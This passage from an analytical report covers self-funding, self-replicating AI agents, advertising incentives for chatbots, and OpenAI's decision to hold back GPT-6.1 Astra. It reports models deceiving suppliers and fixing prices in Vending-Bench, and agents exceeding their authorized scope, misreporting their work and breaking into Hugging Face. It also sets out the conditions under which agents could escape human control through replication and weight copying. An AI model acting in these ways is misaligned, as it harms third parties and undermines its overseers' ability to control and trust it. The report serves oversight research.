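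The improvement did not last. Fable 5 was lying to suppliers again less than two weeks later, and Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes in July. Anthropic, however, reported "no new concerning alignment properties" in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and according to TechFeed its own tests found a lower rate of deception than in its other recent models. Both results can be true if a model behaves well in most situations but badly under a strong profit goal. They suggest that developers need to test models with competitors present and with instructions like those that operators under commercial pressure will write.

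The refusals show that training can set limits that an operator's instructions do not easily remove. Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud even when the testers pressed it to, although it was willing to mislead suppliers and fix prices. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it does. If that is right, training has taught the model to avoid conduct that developers can recognize and penalize, and operators who set open-ended goals will mostly get misconduct that is hard to detect. Developers' written rules also limit operators, but they too depend on someone noticing a violation.

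Operators can also respond to a model's limits by choosing another model. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Andon Labs replaced Gemini with a GPT model after an agent running on Gemini lost $6,000 managing a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs switched because of the poor results, not because Gemini was too honest. But an operator who ranks models only by final balance cannot tell whether a model earned less because it was less capable or because it was more honest, and would have preferred Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 in either case. A developer that trains its models to refuse profitable misconduct therefore depends on customers who value the refusal, or on laws that make the misconduct expensive.

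## Agents that must earn money to keep running

Anthropic covered the early losses of its office shop while people redesigned it. A few developers have built agents that get no such support. These agents pay for their own computing and shut down when the money runs out. If they also paid for copies of themselves, the result could be direct selection. One widely discussed attempt to set this up is Automaton, which the engineer Sigil Wen released in February 2026.

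### How Automaton works

Conway Research's *Automaton* describes a program of the same name that runs a language model in a continuous loop and gives it money to spend. A person installs the program, names the agent and writes a *genesis prompt*, the instruction it starts from. The program then creates a cryptocurrency wallet and obtains a key for Conway Cloud, which rents out servers and sells access to models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On each turn the model receives its balance and recent history, then uses tools to write code, run a website, register a domain or send money. It pays in *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep their value close to that of a currency such as the dollar.

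The agent's balance determines how much computing it uses. With plenty of credit, it runs on one of the strongest models. As credit falls, the agent has a greater need to earn but becomes less capable, because it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. At the "critical" level, it uses the model as little as possible while looking for "any path to revenue", and at zero it stops.

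A successful agent can start a copy of itself by renting another server, funding a new wallet and writing a genesis prompt for the copy. The copy pays part of its revenue to its parent, according to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher. An agent can also edit its own code while it runs. The software limits how often the agent can do this and logs every edit so that the agent's creator can inspect it.

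Three rules restrict how an automaton earns money. The first forbids harm, fraud and breaking into other systems, and it takes priority over the automaton's survival. The second requires honest work that others pay for voluntarily. The third forbids the automaton to misrepresent what it is or does, but lets it keep its strategy secret from strangers. The automaton cannot edit these rules, and every copy inherits them.

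The rules are far stricter than the instructions in Vending-Bench, but they still depend on a language model following them. In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 5 proposed price floors despite its own legal doubts. The software protects the rules from the agent, but anyone who downloads the code may edit it and delete them.

An agent that only has to pay for its server has a limited earnings goal, but the ability to copy itself can remove that limit. Suppose a copy costs $300 to start. An agent that earns $10 a day more than it spends can pay for a copy every 30 days, while one that earns $2 more needs 150 days. If every copy does as well as its parent, the first agent's line has 32 members after 150 days and the second's has two. An agent that stops earning once it breaks even has no copies. Selection could therefore favour agents that maximize profit even if no creator had asked for one, provided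 that the copies inherit whatever made the parent profitable.

### Whether such agents cover their costs

Wen claimed soon after the release that thousands of automatons were running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him. He cited the number of agents checking GitHub, the site that hosts the code, for updates. Such checks do not show whether an agent earns anything, and one person can start many agents. Wen also said he was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, that they ran out within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. This suggests strong demand for servers, but the agents could have been spending their owners' deposits rather than money they had earned.

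Wen would not give details of the strategies that made money, comparing successful agents to human traders, who do not advertise their methods. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines* quotes the project's website as claiming that the first automaton "is earning". But Conway Research also gives creators a command for adding money to an agent's account. An automaton can therefore survive for months without a customer, and its survival is evidence of market success only if someone separates its revenue from the money its creator added.

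The few accounts from people or agents running these systems are discouraging and unverified. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis writes as an automaton called Fortune Cat, which had run for more than 230 hours and had about $7.61 in credit. The post lists ways to earn money and asks readers for tips, but gives no revenue figure. Fortune Cat had also started 371 "worker agents", all of which had stopped. They were more like temporary staff than offspring, since they were short-lived and worked on tasks of at most four hours.

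*Day 61* (2026) reports that a separate experiment, in which agents publish software tools, had made $3 in total after two months. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats a claim that a Japanese project gave six agents $600 each and one of them kept itself running. Because only one of the six succeeded, luck is as good an explanation as skill.

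Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need to become fully independent of its owner. It would have to work without supervision, obtain and spend its own resources, move or copy itself so that no single party could easily shut it down, and change its methods as conditions change. An agent pays its own way when its expected revenue over a period at least equals its costs:

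E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, making transactions and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues cite a builder's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run. Using it around the clock would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 out of $200 in revenue for all the other costs.

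Two versions of the preprint differ on how close agents are to this point. In the 16 March version, Qu and colleagues write that agents can already cover their costs on a range of benchmark tasks. In the 13 April version, they emphasize a benchmark of freelance projects on which leading agents had succeeded only 2.5% of the time. That result dates from 2025 and probably understates what agents can do now, because models have improved a great deal since.

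Neither version treats benchmark success as proof that an agent could run a business. An agent running a business would have to keep finding work, instead of being given a task as it is in a benchmark. Many websites ban automated accounts or demand proof of identity, and strangers may try to trick the agent into sending them its money. Small errors also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

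### Whether copies inherit anything that selection can act on

The best independent evidence about copying comes from an earlier project, Spore.fun, which began in December 2024. Its agents financed themselves by issuing *meme coins*, cryptocurrencies that people buy mainly because of online attention. An agent could produce offspring if the total value of its coin reached $500,000. The offspring's settings, such as how often they posted online, would differ at random from the parent's. Agents that missed the target were meant to delete themselves. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project through posts, transaction records and interviews with its developers, and counted 13 offspring over four generations. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

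Spore.fun's agents reproduced in a real market, but the market probably did not select for anything they could pass on. Speculators bought some coins almost as soon as they appeared, before the agents behind them had done much. Automated traders wiped out the first generation by buying up new coins at launch. When survival depends so heavily on what happens at launch, inherited settings can have little effect on it. The developers also rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect later generations, so human programmers made the most important adaptation in the project.

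Hu and Rong found more interesting changes in the agents' memories. Two sibling agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical settings. After about two weeks of separate conversations on the social network X, Adam rejected human involvement in the design of its offspring and Eve welcomed it. One of the project's founders then drew up different rules for their descendants. Memory can make agents differ without any change to the model, but these agents' memories were also easy to corrupt. People found they could get an agent to repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times.

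A simpler system, EternalSeedBox, shows inheritance more clearly, although it contains no language model. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, designed a program that rents a server, shares freely licensed videos and pays its rent in Bitcoin. Every twelve hours each copy checks its funds and may extend its lease or start another copy. Copies inherit a number called caution, *c*, with a small random change. A copy can reproduce only if it would have enough money left to keep running for

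60 × (1 + c) days

The least cautious copy possible, with *c* at 0.35, needs to keep 81 days of rent, and the most cautious, at 0.9, needs 114.

A 510-day simulation of the program produced 268 births and 190 deaths. While money was coming in, the less cautious half of the copies reproduced about 50% faster than the others. They also shut down at a slightly lower rate when income stopped, and Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution. But by day 450, low-caution copies made up about 40% of the population and high-caution copies about 43%, while the group in between had shrunk. A single run with such mixed results is weak evidence about which trait would become dominant.

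The simulation also could not test whether the copies would earn their rent, because a separate program paid them at random. The payment rate was set to ten times the rent because about half the payments failed to arrive. Without that income, €10,000 paid for a fleet of 33 copies, and the last one stopped on day 153. Real customers would have to pay about ten times the usual commercial price for storage.

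| | Automaton | Spore.fun | EternalSeedBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a copy inherits | Code and rules, with a new genesis prompt from the parent | Settings with random changes | Code and one number that changes at random |
| What pays for survival | Revenue or the owner's deposits | Speculators buying a coin | Simulated payments unrelated to the service |
| Underlying language model | Chosen from those that developers offer | The same for every agent | None |
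| How people can intervene | Cut off models or servers | Rewrite the code or use a kill switch | Change the code of every copy at once |

Automaton has the richest inheritance of the three, because a parent can write anything in its copy's prompt. But inheritance requires copies to resemble their parents. If a parent that sells research reports tells its copy to build games, the copy may inherit little of what made the parent profitable. Studying selection among automatons would require comparing the earnings of parents and their copies, and Conway Research's documentation doesn't include these figures.

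### The model stays with its developer

None of these projects changes the *weights*, the internal numbers that a language model acquires in training. An automaton can edit its instructions and tools, but its model has the tendencies that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI trained into it. When an agent switches to a newer model, it gets new tendencies that its own record in the market did not produce. If many automatons switched to a more honest model, they could all become more honest at once, regardless of which strategies had been profitable before.

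Selection on instructions alone can still have large effects. In the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, it made agents much more or much less accurate. Prompts that led to profitable misconduct could spread among automatons in the same way, to the extent that the model would follow them.

Qu and colleagues similarly assume that a developer gives the agent a lasting goal, such as survival or steady revenue, and that the agent changes only its methods. An agent could then drift into spam or phishing because these pay better. The developer would still have set the objective, while the market would have shaped how the agent pursued it.

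An agent could escape its dependence on a developer by copying the weights too. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at the separate steps of self-replication in controlled tests, but cautions that success in these tests does not mean they could copy themselves under real conditions. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report Anthropic experiments suggesting that small models may be able to copy themselves, weights included, onto cheap consumer devices within months.

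The model would evolve only if some copies trained further and passed on the changes, because selection needs variation and exact copies of the weights have none. A program that spread by taking over other people's devices would not need customers, so selection would favour copies that were hard to find and remove, and their earnings would hardly matter.

### What people still control

People can stop today's self-funding agents at several points. An automaton on Conway Cloud reaches its model through a server that Conway runs, according to OKX's anonymous post *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*. The model's developer could therefore cut off Conway, and Conway could cut off a single agent. Conway also supplies the servers and handles much of the payment system. The agents on Spore.fun depended on X, which limits how often accounts can post and can suspend accounts it considers manipulative.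 EternalSeedBox rents all its servers from one company. Every copy checks for new code once a minute, so its developer could change or stop them all with one update.

Payment is probably the weakest of these controls. Whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend its contents without a bank's approval. But the money is useful to an agent only while someone accepts it as payment for computing.

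Control over models is stronger for the best commercial systems and much weaker for open-weight models, which an agent could run on a rented server without asking the developer. The owner of the server could still switch it off. Qu and colleagues argue that a line of agents can survive this if it creates new copies faster than others take them down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

This condition is too weak, because copies also stop when they run out of money. If hosts shut down 5% of a population each month and another 10% go bankrupt, the population grows only if the agents add new copies equal to more than 15% of it each month.

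For selection to escape human control, agents would have to run on models that no developer could withdraw, use enough hosts to survive if some shut them down, and pay in a way that nobody could block. They would also have to stop accepting code from anyone who can rewrite them all. Escaping only one of these controls would not be enough. For example, an agent with its own open-weight model still stops if its only host closes the account. The move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario would therefore probably be gradual, with some agents escaping some controls before others.

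Qu and colleagues doubt that hosts and governments can prevent such agents altogether, because an agent can spread across several hosts or countries and pay its own costs from a cryptocurrency wallet. They propose watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental and requiring customers in sensitive settings to prove they are human. Courts could also freeze an agent's funds, and the people who deployed it would remain liable. These measures would make self-funding agents rarer and easier to trace.

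### The case for building them in public

Wen presents open development as a safety measure because he thinks self-funding agents are coming anyway, and that it is better for a community to watch them develop than for companies to build them in private. Public code lets outsiders find flaws and study the rules before the agents become more capable. Dogariu and Pouwelse instead argue for EternalSeedBox on the grounds that a service without an operator could keep material available when companies or governments want it removed. The lack of an operator would also make a harmful service hard to remove.

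Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told Wen that the project was wrong because it lengthens the "feedback distance" between people and AI. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports his view that this now produces low-quality content instead of useful work, and that it raises the risk of an irreversible outcome as AI becomes more powerful. According to bitbank's *ヴィタリック氏、イーサリアムの目的は人間を強化することであり独立型AIの構築ではないと発言*, he also objected that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not really autonomous and increase people's reliance on those companies. The two objections are in tension, since the reliance he dislikes also allows people to switch the agents off.

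COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* criticizes the built-in rules, arguing that a constitution is not the same as alignment. Written rules might still prevent some misconduct, but only a record of the agents' behavior can show how much. Wen's argument for openness would be stronger if Conway published that record, including how many automatons are running, how much of their money comes from customers and how long their copies last. The code is public, but the platform that handles the agents' servers and payments is closed, so outsiders cannot collect these figures themselves.

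## Advertising, subscriptions and written rules against commercial objectives

An automaton has to earn money to keep running, and so does the company that trains its model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules meant to stop their models from pursuing the company's revenue. The pressure on such a rule depends partly on how the company charges, because each way of charging makes different behaviour profitable.

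### What each way of charging rewards

If advertisers pay for each view, a chatbot company gains when people ask more questions and come back more often. If they pay for each click or sale, it gains when conversations turn to things people can buy. A flat subscription brings in the same amount however much the subscriber uses the chatbot, so the most profitable subscribers are those who renew but need little computing. Businesses that connect their own software to a model usually pay for every token, which makes longer output profitable for the company. Some contracts instead charge for each success, such as a resolved complaint, so the company gains from whatever raises the number of successes as the contract measures them.

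Suppose a chatbot can answer a question fully in 400 tokens. It can also give a longer answer that is no more helpful but prompts follow-up questions, so the exchange takes 2,000 tokens. Computing costs $5 per million tokens, or 0.2 cents for the short exchange and 1 cent for the long one. Advertisers pay 2 cents a view, and the long exchange produces 1.6 views on average instead of one. A subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 300 questions, or about 6.7 cents a question. Customers billed by use pay $15 per million tokens, and those billed by result pay 50 cents per solved problem.

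| Way of charging | Profit from short answer (cents) | Profit from long answer (cents) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 1.8 | 2.2 | +0.4 |
| Flat subscription | 6.5 | 5.7 | −0.8 |
| Payment by use | 0.4 | 2.0 | +1.6 |
| Payment by result | 49.8 | 49.0 | −0.8 |

The prices are invented, and customers' reactions could change the order. Long answers cost the subscription business an extra $2.40 per subscriber each month. If a renewal leaves about $17 after computing costs, long answers would pay for themselves the next month only if they raised the chance of renewal by about 14 percentage points. Under payment by result, they would need to raise the share of problems counted as solved by 1.6 points. If the contract counts a problem as solved when the customer stops writing, tedious answers might raise that share by making people give up. Businesses that pay by use can see their bills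 and switch to a more concise model, but they may find it hard to tell padding from necessary work when an agent runs for hours.

Saving on computing can also harm users. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, charging agents for every token led to instructions that made them less accurate. OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2, one of its reasoning models, in January 2026 and again in February, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It said users preferred faster replies and that it was looking for the best balance between speed and quality. The change would also have saved money on subscribers who pay a flat fee, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a decision serves users, the company or both.

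### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024, Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). The Center links his later change of position to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI responded to competition with a "code red" that postponed advertising, along with agents for health and shopping, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. OpenAI announced its advertising test about six weeks later.

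OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that users would always have a way to avoid ads. It also stated that OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads, and people on the free plan can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and past responses to ads. The ads are labelled and appear separately from the answer. During the test, OpenAI did not show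 ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. By August, it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

According to an OpenAI help page, ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its replies. This should stop a hotel chain from buying a recommendation. It does less to keep OpenAI's own interest in revenue from influencing replies, because the conversation helps determine which ads appear. Suppose the company ran an A/B test of two models and released the one that brought in more advertising money per user. That model might often turn conversations towards travel and shopping, even though no advertiser had any contact with it. OpenAI's promise to optimize answers for helpfulness rules out such a choice, but outsiders cannot see which metrics the company uses to decide what to release.

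The pledge about time spent leaves a similar gap. In 2025, OpenAI still tracked how often people returned. Someone who visits briefly every day may see more ads than someone who makes one long visit a week, so a company can earn more from advertising without trying to lengthen sessions.

There is some evidence of restraint. In March 2026, five weeks after the test began, OpenAI updated one of its models to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which encourage people to keep asking. OpenAI does not explain how the model came to use them, but the change probably reduced follow-up questions and therefore ad views.

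Later that month, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It gave no figures and did not define the measures. Even if the result is right, it shows only that people trusted the answers as much as before, which would also happen if the answers had a commercial bias that users could not detect.

### The Model Spec's rule against pursuing revenue

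OpenAI's Model Spec also contains a rule for the model itself, in a section called "No other objectives" that OpenAI added in September 2025. The version of 27 October forbids the model from pursuing any goal that does not follow from the Spec or from the instructions it has received (OpenAI, 2025). The first example of a forbidden goal is revenue or upselling for OpenAI or another provider of language models. Others include avoiding shutdown and accumulating computing power. The rule has the highest level of authority, called "root", so neither operators nor OpenAI's system messages can override it.

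The Spec illustrates the rule with a user on the free plan who is short of money and asks about upgrading. The user needs only quick coding hints and help with emails. A good reply compares the plans and points out that the free one may be enough, while a bad reply urges the user to upgrade. The model may recommend a paid plan if it clearly suits what the user wants.

The rule covers the revenue of AI companies and leaves operators free to set commercial goals. In another example, a store called Acme tells its assistant not to mention other stores unless asked, and then to steer the conversation back to Acme's products. The Spec treats this as a legitimate instruction. OpenAI gives operators broad freedom partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Relying on competition to protect users may work at Acme, where customers know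 whose shop they are in, but it would fail in markets like El and Zou's, where buyers could not recognize a false claim.

Two other root-level rules apply to agents with commercial goals. One requires the agent and the user to agree on what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must ask for approval. Every agreement must set a time when the agent stops until someone confirms a new agreement. In the Spec's example, an agent booking a trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. The agent needs explicit permission to deceive, acquire resources or start other agents.

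These limits restrict an agent's time and scope, and often its spending, but they do not cap what it tries to achieve. If an operator authorized an agent to earn as much as possible for a shop over thirty days with $500 of stock, the agent would still be maximizing within those limits.

Under the other rule, the model should minimize side effects and act as if they were real, even when it believes it is in a simulation. Some models defended their conduct in Vending-Bench on the grounds that the customers were imaginary. A model that followed the rule could not excuse a price agreement that way.

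OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since it added the revenue rule. The October 2025 revision added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant and language that could isolate people. OpenAI's summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change to the revenue rule.

However, OpenAI has worded this commitment in slightly different ways. Its advertising principles of January 2026 state that it does not optimize for time spent. Two months later, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The second wording is more sensible, since a student may benefit from an hour of tutoring. But somebody must then decide which time is beneficial, and a company that sells advertising has a reason to count more of it as beneficial.

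### Anthropic's decision to keep Claude free of advertising

Anthropic announced in February 2026, a few days before ChatGPT's test began, that Claude would carry no advertising. Its *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and unrequested product placements. Anthropic argues that people reveal more to an assistant than to a search engine and may not be able to tell whether a recommendation has a commercial motive. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant should explore causes such as stress or habits, but one that depends on advertising also has a reason to look for something to sell.

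Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the answers, because they reward the company when people spend more time and return more often, even though the most useful conversation may be short. It adds that developers do not yet fully understand how models turn goals into behaviour, so an advertising incentive could have unpredictable effects. Training on heart reactions, for example, unexpectedly taught Meta's chatbot to say goodbye.

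Another prediction in the statement is that advertising will expand once a company depends on it to meet its revenue targets. ChatGPT's ads have spread to more countries, and OpenAI now mentions ads in logged-out sessions on its help page, though the original test did not include those sessions. This expansion affects who sees the ads, but it does not show that OpenAI has weakened the separation between ads and answers.

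Anthropic exaggerates when it describes a helpful answer as Claude's "only incentive". The company relies on business contracts and subscriptions, and it charges many businesses by the token. In the invented example above, padding was more profitable under payment by use than under advertising. Refusing ads removes one commercial pressure but leaves others. Still, anyone can check for ads by looking at the screen, whereas users cannot inspect the reward a model was trained on.

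Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have in Claude's constitution, a document that also guides the model's training. The January 2026 version tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way of a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, Claude can write code for a user who just wants it to work, but should help a user learn if they want to become a better programmer. Claude can also offer emotional support while helping the person find support elsewhere.

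Under the constitution, Claude should consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its own conduct could cause Anthropic. Beyond that, Anthropic's interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice, and Anthropic does not want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake. Claude should therefore help with a critical news story about Anthropic just as it would with one about another company.

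Anthropic's guidance is harder to apply than OpenAI's ban on pursuing revenue, because a model that is supposed to avoid harming Anthropic's reputation might play down a fault in an Anthropic product, even though the constitution prohibits special treatment for the company. OpenAI's rule gives less guidance on protecting the company's image, which is also a commercial interest. Either developer could test for the problem by asking its model to assess identical faults in its own products and a competitor's.

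### How a written rule becomes behaviour

A published rule affects a model only when someone uses it in training or in the model's instructions. Staff can fine-tune the model on conversations that illustrate the rule, or have people or another model grade new replies against it and use the grades as a reward. In 2024, *Introducing the Model Spec* linked OpenAI's Model Spec to training from human feedback and said the company would explore how far models could learn from it directly. OpenAI now also uses *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers.

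The grader has to recognize a violation. That is easy in the free-plan example, where the user explained what they needed and said money was tight. It is harder when a user asks only which plan is best, because praise for the paid plan may be honest advice or a sales pitch. A grader that misses subtle violations will teach the model to avoid only the obvious ones.

Other rewards can also outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule. Suppose a reply that subtly encourages upgrading earns an extra 0.15 in reward because users who receive it come back more often. The grader deducts 0.2 for breaking the rule but detects only half the violations, so the average deduction is 0.1 and training will favour the forbidden reply. The staff could correct this by improving the grader, raising the deduction or removing the signal based on return visits. But they would first have to discover the problem, which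 might not be apparent from either the rule or the model's own account of its goals.

OpenAI acknowledges several such failures. Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec, accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, or miss situations that arise in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT, for example, had learned flattery that the Spec prohibited.

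Tests can catch some of these failures before release. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the Spec. Researchers reviewed each conversation and its brief note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking then scored every reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median score of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test does not weight the rules by importance or by how often they matter in practice. Some of the improvement since GPT-4o also comes from changes to the Spec after OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

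The test gives little information about any single rule because it averages fewer than three conversations per point. A model that tried to upsell in 10% of relevant cases would pass three independent tests in a row about 73% of the time. The conversations are also simple and cooperative, and they don't cover agents that take actions, which OpenAI tests separately. A model that treats the free-plan user fairly might still favour OpenAI's services when it spends a company's money on software.

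A developer could refuse to release any model that upsells more than a set number of times in such a test. Guo and Wolfe present their scores as a way to measure progress and do not set a pass mark. Without a pass mark, a company could publish a rule, train on it, measure compliance and still release a less compliant model because its usage figures were better.

### Testing whether a model favours a sponsor

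Commercial bias can come from an operator's instructions or from training, and the two need different tests. To test the effect of instructions, a researcher could ask a model to choose between two equivalent flights priced at $350 and $600, and tell it in some trials that the operator earns a commission on the $600 flight. The difference in how often the model recommends that flight measures the effect of the commission. Under the Model Spec, an operator may ask for some favouritism, so it would be more revealing to check whether the model hides the cheaper flight, lies about it, or denies having a sponsor when the user asks.

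Models would probably differ on such a test, as the sellers in *Toolflation* differed in honesty under the same instruction. But an assistant advising a buyer might not behave like a seller.

Bias from training is harder to detect. An auditor could ask ChatGPT the same questions on a plan with ads and a plan without them, then count recommendations of advertisers' products. If the true rates were 22% and 20%, the auditor would need about 6,500 answers from each plan for an 80% chance of finding the difference. The comparison would also miss any bias that both plans shared because they used the same model. A better design would check whether ChatGPT recommended companies more often after they began to advertise, relative to similar companies that did not advertise.

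### Whether the rules depend on revenue

Customers may reward a developer for written rules against commercial objectives. A business that lets an agent choose its suppliers has a strong reason to avoid an agent that earns commissions, and people who discuss their health or marriages with a chatbot may pay for one that doesn't promote products. Anthropic uses this to attract customers. OpenAI also has a commercial reason for restraint, because advertisers would gain little from a chatbot whose recommendations nobody believed. On this view, the rules are a real product decision that competition can help to sustain.

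The opposing view is that companies keep these rules only while they can afford to. Altman's change of mind about advertising supports this view, as does Anthropic's promise to be transparent "should we need to revisit this approach". But Altman had only said he disliked advertising and had made no binding commitment to avoid it, and OpenAI kept the Spec's rule against pursuing revenue when it introduced ads.

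How much revenue a company gives up by refusing ads depends on how many people use its product for free. A free user who sees 100 ads a month at 2 cents each brings in $2. Ignoring computing costs, a company without ads would need about one additional $20-a-month subscriber for every ten free users to match that. Anthropic concentrates on businesses, so it gives up relatively little. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in early 2026, according to eWeek's *The Ads Are Here*, and most people will not pay for a chatbot. Altman replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, whereas ads let OpenAI serve billions who cannot afford a subscription. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but an ad-free policy does cause social harm if it leaves poorer users with a weaker model or none.

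The law only partly limits these choices. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Legislators dropped a provision against using unpredictable rewards to increase engagement, so the law does not stop a company from training a chatbot to increase return visits. General consumer law may matter more for advertising. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that promised independent answers and secretly let advertisers influence them could face legal action.

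Public promises also make it harder for a company to change its policy, since customers and regulators can compare its conduct with its words. This works well for Anthropic's ban on ads, because people would notice if the company dropped it. But OpenAI could give advertising revenue some weight in choosing between two models without changing the Spec or putting an ad inside an answer. To make its promise as easy to check as Anthropic's, OpenAI would have to let an outside auditor see the rewards used in training and the measures that decide which model it releases.

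## Developers deciding whether to hold back a model

Outsiders rarely learn why a company releases one version of a model and not another, but two decisions about holding models back became public in 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most capable model, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Competition rewards companies for releasing stronger models sooner, so the two decisions help show whether a developer can resist that pressure.

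### A model that finished more and asked less

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex tasks with little human help, over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also fell short in how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

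Most of the detail comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* summarizes other parts of the Journal's report. The model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the Journal that it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. These accounts don't include figures for how often the model overstepped.

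The same training may have caused both the improvement and the fault. An agent that finds a folder locked can give up, ask for access or look for a way around the lock. Training that rewards finished tasks encourages the agent to look for a way around unless the grader notices that it had no permission.

Customers might not object enough to correct this. A cautious agent might finish 80 of every 100 tasks and never exceed its authority, while a persistent one finishes 90 but oversteps in two. If a finished task is worth $50, the persistent agent produces $500 more per 100 tasks, so its owner gains as long as each overstep costs the owner less than $250 on average. An overstep that damages somebody else's computers may cost the owner nothing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that was not part of the test the agents were in.

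OpenAI made staying within scope a condition of release, even though customers also pay for persistence. Staying within scope is a property of a bounded agent, but the condition, like the scope agreements in OpenAI's Model Spec, still allows an agent to maximize within its limits.

Jain's word "bar" suggests a minimum standard, and that the reduction in laziness could not make up for falling short of it. But Jain also said there is "a trade-off" in anything regarding safety and alignment, so the minimum may depend on what OpenAI would have to give up to meet it.

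A minimum is also only as reliable as the test used to check it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, it described a test that gave models a difficult or impossible task and the opportunity to exceed their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, exceeded its target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI told customers they could therefore delegate to Astra "with greater confidence".

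Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through software the targets depend on. A model can therefore have a perfect score on one test of scope and do worse than its predecessor on another. OpenAI's decision to pause GPT-6.1 Astra's release shows that it was willing to act on its own tests, but those tests may not have measured the whole problem.

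### What the delay cost OpenAI

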